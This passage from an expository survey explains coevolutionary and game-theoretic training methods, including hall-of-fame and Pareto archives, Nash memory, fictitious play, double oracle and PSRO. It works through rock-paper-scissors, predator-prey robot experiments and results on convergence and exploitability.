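The proof also needs unlimited memory. If the algorithm deletes s to save space, the mixture that s ruled out can return. Archives are meant to keep enough of the evidence without keeping all of it. In some games, a few opposing strategies are enough. *The challenge of accurate evaluation*, which describes work by De Jong and Bucci, gives an example from a small version of Nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects from heaps. The second player has nine distinct strategies, but a first player's position on two scales, built from five of those strategies, determines its result against all nine. For most games, nobody knows in advance how many opposing strategies are enough.

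### Free lunches

In the 1990s David Wolpert and William Macready proved the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that any two search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. An algorithm that beats random search on some problems must therefore do worse than random search on others. In *Coevolutionary free lunches* (2005), they found that self-play can be an exception. When players train together to produce a champion that will later face an opponent, some algorithms do better than others even on average over all problems.

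A small example shows why. Suppose there are two candidates, X and Y, and two tests. Each candidate passes or fails each test, so there are 16 possible tables of results. The goal is to look at only two results and then submit a candidate that passes both tests.

- One algorithm tries X on both tests. It submits X if X passes both and otherwise submits Y. It succeeds in 7 of the 16 tables: four where X passes both tests, and three others where Y does.
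- Another algorithm tries X and Y on the first test and submits one that passed. It succeeds in only 6.

In ordinary optimisation, one evaluation fully measures a candidate's quality but, averaged over all problems, gives no information about the other candidates, so the choice of which to try next makes no difference. In coevolution, each evaluation measures only part of a candidate's quality, and some combinations of results are more useful than others.

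This advantage is narrow. Most of the possible problems in the average are tables of results with no pattern, so the better algorithm gains only by choosing its matches efficiently. The result is no reason to expect that algorithm to win at chess or StarCraft. Wolpert and Macready also found that the original theorems still hold for the kind of coevolution typical in biology, where nobody picks a champion.

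In *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution*, Service and Tauritz (2008) called which classes of coevolution have free lunches an open question, and proposed sorting the classes by solution concept. Their framework compares solutions using Ficici's "weak preference" relation. As Service defines it, one solution is preferred to another if every collection of candidates and tests in which the second is a solution lies inside a larger collection in which the first is a solution. If a to g are all the tests and the solution concept is best average score, X is preferred to Y, because any selection of tests that favours Y is part of the full set, which favours X.

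### How long it takes to find an equilibrium

Runtime analysis asks how many steps an algorithm needs, which monotonicity leaves open. Lehre (2022), in *Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation*, proved the first such theorem for competing populations. The game is called BILINEAR. A predator x and a prey y are each strings of n bits, and only their numbers of ones, |x| and |y|, matter. Apart from a constant, the predator's payoff is

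(|x| − βn)(|y| − αn)

where α and β are settings between 0 and 1. Predators try to raise this number and prey try to lower it. The equilibrium is at |x| = βn and |y| = αn. Elsewhere the two sides chase each other around it, much like agents in the disc game. If predators have too many ones, prey do better with fewer. Once prey have too few, predators do better with fewer as well, and when predators drop below βn, prey want more ones again.

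Lehre's algorithm, PDCoEA, draws two predator-prey pairs at random. The first pair wins if replacing its predator with the second pair's would not raise the predator's score, and replacing its prey with the second pair's would not lower that score. Otherwise the second pair wins. The algorithm copies the winning pair and flips each bit of the copy with a small probability. It repeats these steps until it has a new generation. This comparison is nontransitive. Lehre gives four pairs around the equilibrium that each beat the next, with the last beating the first.

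PDCoEA nevertheless gets close to the equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n. To prove this, Lehre divided the route into a series of levels and showed that three things hold at each one:

- The algorithm has some chance of producing a pair at the next level.
- Pairs that have already reached the next level multiply from one generation to the next.
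- The population is large enough that bad luck rarely wipes out these gains.

The theorem applies only when prey have more than 80% ones at equilibrium and predators have fewer than 20%. Random starting strings have about 50%, so both populations first lose ones, and then the prey gain them until they are near the target, without having to complete a full cycle. The theorem also covers only approximate solutions. Lehre attributes these limits to the analysis, since in experiments a well-tuned PDCoEA found the exact equilibrium for any α and β.

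The required settings are extreme too. Each population needs at least 2,000 ln n members, or about 9,200 for strings of 100 bits, and mutation must flip no more than about one bit per 83 strings. Taken at face value for 100 bits, the theorem's upper limit on the number of pairs created is above 10^15. That is far fewer than the 10^30 possible strings on each side, but it doesn't show how long a real run would take.

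Lehre also proved that if mutation flips more than ln 2 (about 0.69) bits per string on average, PDCoEA almost certainly needs exponential time on any problem that doesn't have a huge number of solutions. Each string gets fewer than two copies per generation on average, and at a rate of ln 2 only half of the copies are unchanged, so the population loses good strings as fast as selection can multiply them. One flip per string, a common default in evolutionary algorithms, is above this limit. Neither theorem covers rates between 0.012 and 0.69.

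### Averages that spiral outward

The way an algorithm combines results can also determine whether it finds the equilibrium. Hevia Fajardo and Lehre (2023), in *How Fitness Aggregation Methods Affect the Performance of Competitive CoEAs*, studied BILINEAR with whole numbers instead of bitstrings. Each side has one parent, which produces a batch of offspring by adding or subtracting random amounts. Every offspring plays all the offspring on the other side, and the best on each side becomes the next parent. The two versions of the algorithm differ only in whether "best" means the best average result or the best worst-case result.

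Suppose the opposing offspring are at −1 and 3, measured from their equilibrium value. The payoff is again the product of the two positions:

| Own position | Against −1 | Against 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −6 | −2 | −6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 6 | 2 | −2 |

Averaging gives 2 the highest score, and would give 20 an even higher one, while the worst case gives the highest score to 0, which is the equilibrium. Hevia Fajardo and Lehre proved that the version using averages circles the equilibrium and, on average, ends each lap further away. With overwhelming probability, it takes time exponential in its starting distance to find the equilibrium. The version using worst cases also circles, but it finds the equilibrium in polynomial time, assuming that it creates offspring deterministically. In experiments, the two versions differed in the same way in all the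 other search spaces they tried.

The successful version keeps no record of past opponents, and the best worst case isn't a monotonic solution concept. So an algorithm can find an equilibrium quickly without guaranteeing monotonic progress, at least in a game this simple.

### Keeping an equilibrium

An algorithm can also find an equilibrium and then lose it. Without an outside measure of quality, it is hard to know when to stop the run and save the result. *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) calls an algorithm stable if, once the share of all predator-prey pairs that are at the equilibrium reaches a given level, the share almost certainly stays above that level for a time exponential in the population size.

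Their test for stability compares what selection adds with what mutation removes. Suppose half of the predators and half of the prey are at the equilibrium, so a quarter of all pairs are too. If selection raises each half to three quarters, the share of pairs at the equilibrium rises to 9/16. Mutation must then leave more than 4/9 of these pairs unchanged for the share to stay above a quarter. Selection must also outweigh mutation for every other combination that gives a quarter of all pairs, such as all of the predators and a quarter of the prey.

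Too high a mutation rate makes any algorithm of this type unstable, but too low a rate slows the search. Benford and Lehre cite an experiment in which a version of PDCoEA adjusted its own mutation rate, which settled just below the threshold for failure even though the algorithm was not given that threshold.

The paper also lists later runtime theorems for other classes of games, including some symmetric zero-sum games and combinatorial games. Its own main guarantee is for strict equilibria, in which any player who deviates alone does worse. Rock-paper-scissors has no strict equilibrium, because its only equilibrium is to play each throw equally often, and every throw does equally well against that mixture.

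## Experiments with archives, halls of fame and Nash memory

The guarantee of monotonic progress assumes that a search never deletes a strategy it will need, but a population of fixed size has to discard old individuals to make room for new ones. If a skill has a drawback and no current opponent makes it useful, selection removes it. *Turing Learning with Nash Memory* (Wang, 2017) explains that a skill that doesn't affect fitness can also disappear, because chance decides whether the individuals with it reproduce. If half of a population of 100 has such a skill, standard population genetics predicts that it is equally likely to spread to everyone or vanish, and that this takes about 140 generations on average. Mutation makes loss more likely because it breaks skills more easily than it creates them.

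Losing a skill matters if opponents that require it return, as they do in a nontransitive cycle. Researchers therefore began to store past individuals in an archive outside the population. The simplest archives hold the best individuals of the last few generations. Later archives hold champions from the whole run, opponents chosen for how informative they are, or a mixture of strategies.

### The hall of fame

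In *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (1997), Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed three techniques and tested them on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. The best known is the hall of fame, which keeps the best individual of every generation as an opponent for later ones. Evolutionary algorithms normally save good individuals so that they can reproduce, but Rosin and Belew argued that they are also worth saving as test opponents, and can stay useful for testing much longer than for reproduction. For example, a champion from generation 3 may have no useful genes left to pass on, but games against it can still show that generation 300 has lost the ability to beat it.

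The other two techniques protect variety in the current population. Competitive fitness sharing splits the credit for beating an opponent among all the players who beat it, like the resource sharing in the coin-toss game. Suppose nine players each beat opponents 1 and 2, while a tenth beats only opponent 3. The tenth player ranks last by number of wins, but with sharing it scores 1, while each of the other nine scores 1/9 + 1/9, or about 0.22. Shared sampling reduces the number of matches by choosing a small but varied set of opponents. It adds strong opponents one at a time, favouring those that beat players none of the chosen opponents can beat.

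Fitness sharing protects a rare skill only while some opponent still tests it. The hall of fame can protect the skill for longer because it keeps old opponents after they leave the population.

### Predator and prey robots

In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano (1998) tested the hall of fame on a task with no known best strategy. They simulated two small wheeled robots in a square arena 47 cm wide, each controlled by a simple neural network. The predator had a camera. The prey had only short-range infrared sensors but could move twice as fast. The predator won if it touched the prey within 50 seconds. Nolfi and Floreano evolved two populations of 100 for 100 generations and repeated the experiment ten times.

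At first, each robot faced the opposing champions of the previous ten generations. The populations went around a cycle with two strategies on each side:

| Strategy | Beats | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predator chases | Prey that stays still | The prey often detects the predator too late |
| Prey runs fast | Predator that chases | The prey is twice as fast |
| Predator waits | Prey that runs fast | The prey comes within reach |
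| Prey stays still | Predator that waits | The two never meet |

An archive of the previous ten champions is too short to stop a cycle that takes nearly forty generations. In the best of the ten runs, the prey started running fast in generation 21, gave it up 15 generations later and rediscovered it in generation 58. For about half of the generations in between, the archive would have included no fast runners, so predators were not penalized for forgetting how to catch one.

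Nolfi and Floreano then drew the ten opponents at random from all earlier generations. To measure progress, they had each generation's champion play every opposing champion of the run, earlier and later. The average score over the ten runs had not improved with recent opponents, but with the hall of fame it rose throughout and ended close to the maximum. The robots used the same kinds of strategy as before, but refined them instead of switching between them.

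These scores overstate the gain, because the hall-of-fame robots had trained against the same champions used to measure them. Matches between the best robots of the two versions are a fairer comparison. Nolfi and Floreano found that the hall-of-fame robots were still more successful in these matches, but with a smaller advantage than in the scores, and results varied a lot between runs.

The result was reversed in a second experiment, where the prey also had a camera with a wide field of view. Both populations improved steadily even when they trained only against recent opponents. Adding the hall of fame further raised scores against the run's own champions, but in direct matches the robots trained against recent opponents tended to beat those trained with the hall of fame.

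Nolfi and Floreano's explanation is that robots face recent opponents less often as the archive grows. By generation 100, a robot whose ten opponents are drawn at random from all earlier generations faces an average of only one champion from the latest ten generations, and about a third of robots face none. If predators discover a new trick, prey play most of their matches against predators that don't use it. The hall of fame helped when forgetting was the main obstacle, but when the populations were already improving without it, the reduced exposure to new opponents may have done more harm than the memory did good.

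### Archives of informative tests

A hall of fame selects opponents that played well, but a weak player may be the only one that exposes a particular flaw. Stricter admission rules can guarantee that each new entry is an improvement, but they may also bring progress to a halt. In the dominance tournament, which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen introduced in 2002, a new champion enters the archive only if it beats every champion already there. If the archive holds rock and paper, scissors can't enter because it loses to rock, and the archive never changes again.

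In 2004 de Jong, in *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive*, proposed an archive, IPCA for short, that accepts specialists. It stores candidates and tests separately and aims for the Pareto-optimal set. Each test gives a pass or a fail, and the rules are:

- A new candidate enters if no stored candidate dominates it or has exactly the same results on the stored tests.
- IPCA discards a stored candidate once another dominates it.
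- A new test enters if it is needed to show that a new candidate deserves a place, or if it defeats a new candidate that passes all the stored tests.
- IPCA never discards a test.

These rules guarantee that once a stored candidate passes a set of stored tests, some stored candidate will always pass that whole set, because a candidate leaves only when another does at least as well on every stored test, and the tests all remain.

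De Jong tried IPCA on a number game called compare-on-one, in which each candidate and each test is a list of three numbers. A test checks only the position where its own number is highest, and a candidate passes if its number there is at least as high. De Jong measured progress by a candidate's lowest number, so improving in only one position did not count as progress unless that position held the lowest number. To make the game harder, De Jong used mutations that added anything from −0.15 to +0.10, and rounded numbers down to a multiple of 0.25 before comparing them. Most mutations were therefore harmful, and a good one often changed no results.

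Over 10,000 generations, IPCA raised the lowest number steadily. DELPHI, an earlier method, accepts newcomers only if they dominate an existing individual. It was faster than IPCA without rounding but failed with rounding, because it couldn't keep variants that might lead to an improvement later. The search that supplied IPCA's candidates got worse when it ran without the archive, and so did a simpler form of coevolution.

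### Forgetting when archives have limits

IPCA's store of tests kept growing, although its store of candidates stayed small. De Jong therefore developed a layered version, LAPCA, that discards tests. The top layer contains the candidates that no other dominates. The second contains those that no other would dominate if the top layer were removed, and so on for a fixed number of layers. LAPCA keeps only the tests that distinguish between candidates in the same layer or in neighbouring layers.

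De Jong showed that no number of layers is enough to rule out forgetting. An example with two layers shows how it happens. Suppose the archive contains candidate A, which passes only test 1, and candidate B, which passes tests 1 and 2. Three more candidates then arrive, each with a new test that only it can pass:

| Newcomer | Tests it passes | Candidates kept | Test kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1, 2, 3 | C and B | 3 |
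| D | 3, 4 | D and C | 4 |
| E | 4, 5 | E and D | 5 |

When C arrives, LAPCA drops A. The remaining candidates both pass tests 1 and 2, so LAPCA also drops those tests because they no longer distinguish between candidates. D then appears to dominate C, although it fails both dropped tests. Once E arrives, no candidate in the archive passes test 1 or 2, even though each new candidate dominated all the others on the tests available at the time.

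In practice LAPCA did better than this suggests. It made sustained progress on the rounded version of compare-on-one with small, stable archives. Both archives also kept improving on two intransitive test problems, where the same search without an archive did much worse. LAPCA can still fail if certain sequences of events occur, and these experiments can't show how often they occur in larger games.

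MaxSolve, which de Jong introduced in 2005, aims for the best average score instead. It keeps a limited number of candidates, chosen for how many stored tests they pass, and discards tests that none of them passes. In de Jong's experiments on an abstract problem, it was more efficient than IPCA for a range of settings. But it can drop a specialist that passes few tests, and then it also discards the tests that only that specialist could pass. Even with unlimited space, the top candidate can alternate between X and Y as in Ficici's analysis, although the highest number of tests passed never falls.

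### Nash memory

In 2003 Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack proposed Nash memory, an archive that stores a mixed strategy. Wang describes its two stores, N and M. N contains the strategies in the current equilibrium mixture. M contains strategies that aren't in the mixture now but may become useful again.

An update has four steps:

1. The search proposes a new strategy.
2. The new strategy plays the mixture in N and is accepted only if it wins on average.
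3. The algorithm calculates an equilibrium among the new strategy and everything in N and M.
4. Strategies with a positive probability in this equilibrium form the new N, and the others form the new M. If M is over its size limit, the algorithm deletes some of them.

Suppose the memory holds rock and paper. With only those two available, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so N contains paper and M contains rock. Scissors now arrives and beats paper by 1, so the algorithm accepts it and looks for a mixture of all three. If the mixture plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, its average payoffs are:

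- p − s against rock
- s − r against paper
- r − p against scissors

The algorithm maximises the lowest of the three. They always add up to zero, so the lowest can't be above zero, and it reaches zero only if r = p = s = 1/3. Rock moves from the reserve into N, which now contains all three throws. If the search produces rock again, nothing changes, because rock only draws with the mixture on average.

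The update worked because rock was still in the reserve. Without one, the algorithm would have deleted rock when paper arrived:

| Newcomer | Mixture with a reserve | Reserve | Mixture without a reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | Empty | Rock |
| Paper | Paper | Rock | Paper |
| Scissors | One third each | Empty | Scissors |
| Rock | One third each | Empty | Rock |

The version without a reserve goes around the same cycle as simple self-play, even though it calculates an exact equilibrium at every step. Wang lists several ways to choose what to delete from a full reserve: the lowest-scoring strategies, those the mixture has used least, or random ones. Deleting by score can remove a strategy that would be useful later. For example, when the memory holds rock and paper, rock has the lower score, but rock is the one that will beat scissors.

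Ficici and Pollack tested Nash memory on the intransitive number game. Between memory updates, a population evolved for 30 generations against the current mixture, which stayed fixed. Nash memory did better than both an archive of recent champions and the dominance tournament. This is good evidence that it can handle cycles when the search can find the relevant strategies. The number game makes them fairly easy to find, because small changes to a few numbers are enough to produce a winner.

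The original method requires both players to have the same strategies available. *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis, 2006) extended it to games with different roles by giving each side its own pair of stores. Wang found that their test for newcomers, which adds the scores of one new strategy from each side, can miss an improvement. If one scores +1 and the other −2, the test rejects both because the total is negative, even though the first exposes a weakness in the other side's mixture. Testing each side separately solves the problem. Oliehoek and colleagues avoided it in their experiments by proposing only best responses.

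Wang also used a version of Nash memory to infer the rules that simulated robots follow when they gather into a group. One population contained candidate rules, and the other contained classifiers for telling imitation robots from real ones. The memory could reduce computation time by 35.4%. Policy-space response oracles later used the same basic mechanism, as Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) note in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*.

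### What it costs to remember

A complete hall of fame requires more matches with every generation. If each member of a population of 100 plays every past champion, 100 generations take about 500,000 matches, compared with 100,000 if each member plays ten opponents. Over 1,000 generations, the figures are 50 million and 1 million. Drawing a random sample from the archive, as Nolfi and Floreano did, keeps the number of matches per generation constant but makes a robot less likely to meet any particular opponent.

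IPCA has a similar problem, because it must compare each new candidate with the stored ones on a growing set of tests. In Nash memory, a new strategy initially plays only the strategies in the mixture, so rejecting most unsuccessful ones takes little computation. But an accepted strategy must play every strategy in both stores. A memory of 1,000 strategies needs results for almost 500,000 different pairings, and if the game involves luck, each pairing takes many matches.

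These drawbacks explain why designers accept some risk of forgetting. The marker method of Shi and colleagues keeps a limited number of past markers and removes the oldest first. AlphaStar's league also trained against frozen past players, and its designers had to decide how often to use each one. The best choice depends on how long old threats are absent before they return. Researchers can work that out for rock-paper-scissors, but they rarely know it for a game whose strategies they are still discovering.

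### Fresh opponents

An archive contains only what the search has already found, so a champion can still have hidden weaknesses. De Jong proved that IPCA eventually finds the whole Pareto-optimal set if the numbers of candidates and tests are finite and the search has some chance of producing each one. As with other monotonic methods, that may take far too long. *GANGs* (2017) addresses the same difficulty in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fake data and another tries to detect it. It applies Parallel Nash Memory using the best responses that limited computing resources can find.

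Nolfi and Floreano tested their robots for hidden weaknesses by freezing the best champions and evolving new opponents from scratch to beat them, since they couldn't check for weaknesses by looking at the numbers, as researchers can in number games. Against champions from all the experiments described above, the new opponents reached optimal or nearly optimal results within 100 generations. Even robots that beat most of their run's past opponents were vulnerable to a specialist trained against them alone. Nolfi and Floreano concluded that some tasks may have no single strategy that works against everything, in which case cycling through suitable replies may be the best a population can do.

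In a later experiment, Nolfi and Floreano replaced the cameras with light sensors, put a lamp on each robot and added obstacles to the arena. This seemed to produce a more robust prey champion, since newly evolved predators caught the frozen prey less than 15% of the time in eight of ten attempts. However, in nine of the ten original runs, the best coevolved predator caught the best prey at least 25% of the time, so the prey could be caught more often. The new predators failed through disengagement, because their first generations almost never caught the prey. New prey easily learned to escape the best coevolved predators.

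## Fictitious play, double oracle and policy-space response oracles

A learner that keeps its old opponents still has to decide how often to train against each one. The oldest method, fictitious play, gives equal weight to everything the opponent has played. George Brown proposed it under that name in 1949 as a way to calculate equilibria. Two later methods, double oracle and policy-space response oracles (PSRO), can recalculate the weights whenever they add a new strategy.

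### Fictitious play

In each round of fictitious play, both players play a best response to the mixture of moves the other has made so far. The method's answer is the mixture of all past moves, not the latest move. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the exact sequence for rock-paper-scissors when both players start with rock and break ties in a fixed order. They play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times and so on, with each run two moves longer than the last.

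| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.022 |
| 90,000 | 29,800 | 30,000 | 30,200 | 0.0022 |

The players never stop cycling. The run that ends at round 90,000 is 599 scissors long. But each run is a smaller share of the history than the one before, so the mixture approaches equal thirds. Its exploitability falls as the inverse square root of the number of rounds, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many rounds.

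In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that fictitious play converges to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. Her proof gives only a very weak bound on the error after t rounds, proportional to t^(−1/(m+n−2)) when the players have m and n strategies. With 100 strategies on each side, halving this bound takes about 4 × 10^59 times as many rounds.

Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play always converges at least as fast as it does in rock-paper-scissors, where the error shrinks as t^(−1/2). Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, found much slower cases, but only by choosing how the players broke each tie. Wang then built a game with ten strategies per player in which there are no ties after the first round and the error shrinks only as t^(−1/3).

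Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that the rate can be arbitrarily slow. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they constructed a game with (k+1)² − 5 strategies per player and a rate of t^(−1/k). With 76 strategies the rate is t^(−1/8), so a tenfold improvement takes 100 million times as many rounds. Each game consists of a smaller game plus extra strategies. Play follows the smaller game for a long stretch and then passes through the extra strategies, which return the smaller game's relative scores to a point where another long stretch can begin. Abernethy and colleagues developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and checked the proof by computer.

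Much of fictitious play's slowness comes from updating in discrete steps. According to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026), the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t when the players adjust continuously. Outside zero-sum games, fictitious play may not converge at all. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes a variation on rock-paper-scissors, found by Lloyd Shapley in 1964, in which fictitious play never reaches an equilibrium.

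### Double oracle

Fictitious play takes so many rounds because one new move hardly changes a long history. Double oracle ignores how often each strategy was played and calculates new weights for the strategies each round. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) devised it in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* for problems such as a robot choosing a route while an adversary places sensors. A map can have far too many routes to list, but fast algorithms can find the best one once the sensors are in place. A procedure that returns a best response is called an oracle, and double oracle uses one for each side.

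The method has four steps:

1. Give each side a few strategies to start with.
2. Calculate an equilibrium of the game restricted to those strategies.
3. Find each side's best response to the other side's equilibrium mixture, choosing from every strategy in the full game.
4. If either response does better than the current mixture, add the new strategies and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

When the method stops, no strategy in the full game improves on either mixture, so the mixtures are an equilibrium of that game. It has to stop in a finite game because every round before the last adds at least one new strategy. On the robot problem, McMahan and colleagues found the method at least ten times faster than solving the full game directly. Nash memory works similarly, but with whatever strategies an evolutionary search finds.

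### PSRO

In chess or StarCraft, no procedure returns an exact best response. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained an approximate one with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network by trial and error. Their method, PSRO, treats each trained network, or policy, as a single strategy. It repeats these steps:

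1. **Payoff table.** Play the stored policies against each other many times and record the average results.
2. **Meta-strategy solver.** Use the table to give each policy a probability. The resulting mixture is the meta-strategy.
3. **Best response.** Train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from the other player's meta-strategy. The opponents stay fixed, so the learner has a stable target.
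4. **Expansion.** Add the new policies and play the matches missing from the table.
5. **Stopping test.** Stop when the new policies gain almost nothing, or after a set number of rounds.

PSRO reduces to different algorithms depending on how its solver weights the policies found so far. If all the weight is on the latest policy, PSRO is repeated best response, which cycles in rock-paper-scissors. If the weights are equal, it is fictitious play, and if they form a Nash equilibrium, it is double oracle.

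Starting from rock and using a Nash equilibrium, PSRO solves rock-paper-scissors by adding two policies:

| Policies | Meta-strategy | Best response | Exploitability of the meta-strategy | Lowest exploitability of any mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 | 1/3 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | None gains anything | 0 | 0 |

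Adding paper leaves the meta-strategy's exploitability at 1, and adding scissors then lowers it to 0. Progress therefore need not be gradual, and a flat exploitability curve can't show whether a run is stuck or one step from the solution.

The last column shows that adding paper did improve the population. A mixture of one third rock and two thirds paper would lose only a third of a point per game to its best response. The solver did not select that mixture because no strategy in its table beat paper.

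### Overfitting to a training partner

Lanctot and colleagues first measured how badly agents do when they learn only against each other. In their game of laser tag, two agents with a limited view move around a map, and each scores a point for hitting the other twice with a beam. Several pairs trained under conditions that differed only in the random seed, then swapped partners. Each score below is the sum of the two agents' points. PSRO here is a parallel version with ten levels, each trained against a mixture of the levels below it.

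| Map | Training | With training partner | With a stranger | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | Independent | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% |
| Smallest | PSRO | 28.20 | 26.63 | 6% |
| Largest | Independent | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% |
| Largest | PSRO | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15% |

The strangers had learned the same game in the same way, so the losses came from habits that suited only a familiar partner. PSRO agents scored slightly lower with a familiar partner, but their gain with strangers was much larger. On the largest map, five levels did almost as well as ten, losing 16%, while three levels lost 25%. In a game where agents just collected apples, independent training lost only 0.3%, presumably because the agents had little need to respond to each other.

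These scores measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar partners, not how much a determined opponent could win from them. Lanctot and colleagues measured the latter, called exploitability, in Leduc poker, where they could calculate it exactly. They compared PSRO with neural fictitious self-play, which uses neural networks to learn both a best response and the average of past play. PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first but levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable. PSRO still won more against a set of fixed opponents.

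PSRO is probably more exploitable because it picks one policy at the start of a game and keeps it to the end, while neural fictitious self-play learns how to mix its choices at each decision. Mixing complete policies is inefficient when a game has many decisions. For example, ten independent choices between two actions involve 20 actions but 1,024 complete policies. A 2021 variant, extensive-form double oracle, addresses this by adding actions at individual decision points.

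### Comparing populations

PSRO produces a population, so comparing two runs requires a way to compare populations. Balduzzi and colleagues defined relative population performance for this purpose. The policies in one population form the rows of a payoff table, and those in the other form the columns. Each side then plays its best mixture, and the first side's expected payoff is its relative performance. In symbols it is

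pᵀAq

where A is the table and (p, q) is a Nash equilibrium of it.

If one side can play {rock, paper} and the other {rock, scissors}, the first side's best mixture is two thirds rock and one third paper. This mixture wins a third of a point on average against either reply, so the first side's relative performance is 1/3.

Adding a policy to a population can never lower this number, because the best mixture can give the new policy zero probability. Duplicate policies don't change it either, although they can change an average score. But it still depends on the rival population, and populations can form cycles too. The simplest case is three populations, one containing only rock, one only paper and one only scissors.

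If the rival population contains every strategy in a symmetric game, relative performance measures exploitability. The expected loss of the population's best mixture is then the lowest exploitability that any mixture of its strategies can achieve, which researchers call population exploitability. The last column of the rock-paper-scissors table shows this value.

### Training against opponents an agent already beats

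Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed a way to expand a population called rectified Nash. Each policy in the current equilibrium gets its own successor, which trains only against the equilibrium opponents that the policy beats or ties with. For example, the successor to a rock-like policy would train to beat scissors, and other policies in the population would handle paper. The aim is to produce varied specialists instead of several similar compromises.

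Rectified Nash was tested on two versions of Colonel Blotto, in which players divide limited forces between several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. These games are highly nontransitive because a player can beat almost any division of forces by giving up one field and concentrating on the others. Rectified Nash did better than training against the ordinary Nash mixture, and both did far better than self-play. Training against an equally weighted mixture did about as well as training against the Nash mixture.

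Rectified Nash can miss a better strategy that an agent would find only by training against an opponent it loses to. In rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that beats each of the others by 0.3, the only equilibrium is to play the fourth move. Once the population holds rock, paper and scissors, ordinary PSRO finds the fourth move immediately, because it is the only move that gains against an equal mixture of the three. Under rectified Nash, rock's successor trains only against rock and scissors. Rock averages 0.5 against those two and the fourth move averages 0.3, so the successor is rock again. The same happens for paper and scissors, so the population never finds the fourth move.

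With this method, Balduzzi and colleagues wanted to enlarge the "gamescape", the range of results that mixtures of a population can produce. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), reports an objection by Yao and colleagues that a larger gamescape need not be any closer to equilibrium. In the disc game, for example, three agents evenly spaced on a circle around the centre average out to the centre, which is the equilibrium, whatever the circle's radius. Moving them out to the rim makes their wins and losses bigger but doesn't make their best mixture any harder to exploit.

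### Rewards for being different

Most later attempts to produce varied populations add a bonus to the training objective, so that each new policy maximises its expected payoff plus a weighted measure of how much it differs from the existing policies. The survey divides these measures into two kinds. Response diversity is difference in results against other policies, while behavioural diversity is difference in what the policies do. Two chess programs that use different openings but score the same against everyone differ only in behaviour.

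Response diversity enlarges the gamescape, so Yao and colleagues' objection applies to it. In 2023 they proposed policy space diversity, a behavioural measure meant instead to enlarge the set of strategies a population can produce by mixing. A population whose set contains another's can't have higher population exploitability than the other. This guarantee is a better reason to value variety than a larger gamescape, but it doesn't ensure that a particular addition is useful. For example, a chess program that always resigns on move ten would extend the set, but no good mixture would use it.

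A simpler safeguard, used by Lanctot and colleagues, is to give every policy a minimum probability, so that each new policy trains against some old ones outside the equilibrium. In Leduc poker, exploitability was lowest with a large share of this exploration.

### Keeping exploitability from rising

PSRO's exploitability can rise before it falls, even when its solver uses a monotonic solution concept such as Nash equilibrium. According to the survey, in the worst case it rises until the last round.

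Anytime PSRO, which Stephen McAleer and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids this by looking for the least exploitable mixture of the stored policies. With rock and paper in the population, that is the mixture with exploitability 1/3. The payoff table leaves out strategies such as scissors, so it isn't enough to find this mixture. The method instead trains an opponent that can use any strategy, while shifting the mixture towards the policies that do best against this opponent. It then adds the opponent to the population. A later version also adds a policy trained against the other side's latest policy.

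Population exploitability can't rise as a population grows, so a perfect version of this method would never produce a more exploitable mixture than before. But the survey also records a criticism by Yongzhao Wang and colleagues that this guarantee on population exploitability holds under any solver, as long as no policies are removed. A user could train with an ordinary solver and look for the least exploitable mixture only at the end, so steady reported progress is not in itself a reason to train against that mixture.

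### What the guarantees assume

PSRO with a Nash solver is guaranteed to reach equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game if its best responses are exact. The survey gives a weaker sufficient condition, which is that training has some chance of finding a better strategy whenever one exists. Neither condition limits how long reaching equilibrium takes, and the population may have to include every strategy in the game. Brian Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2024 that double oracle can need exponentially many rounds in games with several moves and hidden information.

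Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that using the payoff table more cleverly can't remove this risk. For any solver that uses only the results between stored policies, and for any number of strategies, they constructed a game in which PSRO either never finds an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. A solver with access to the whole game could solve some of these games in a few steps. Each game is built for a particular solver, so the theorem doesn't show how often real games are this hard.

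Reinforcement learning weakens the guarantees further. A run can pass the stopping test simply because its training was too short. The survey calls a result that has passed only this test a "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium". Each entry in the payoff table is also an average over a limited number of games, so errors in the table can give weight to the wrong policies.

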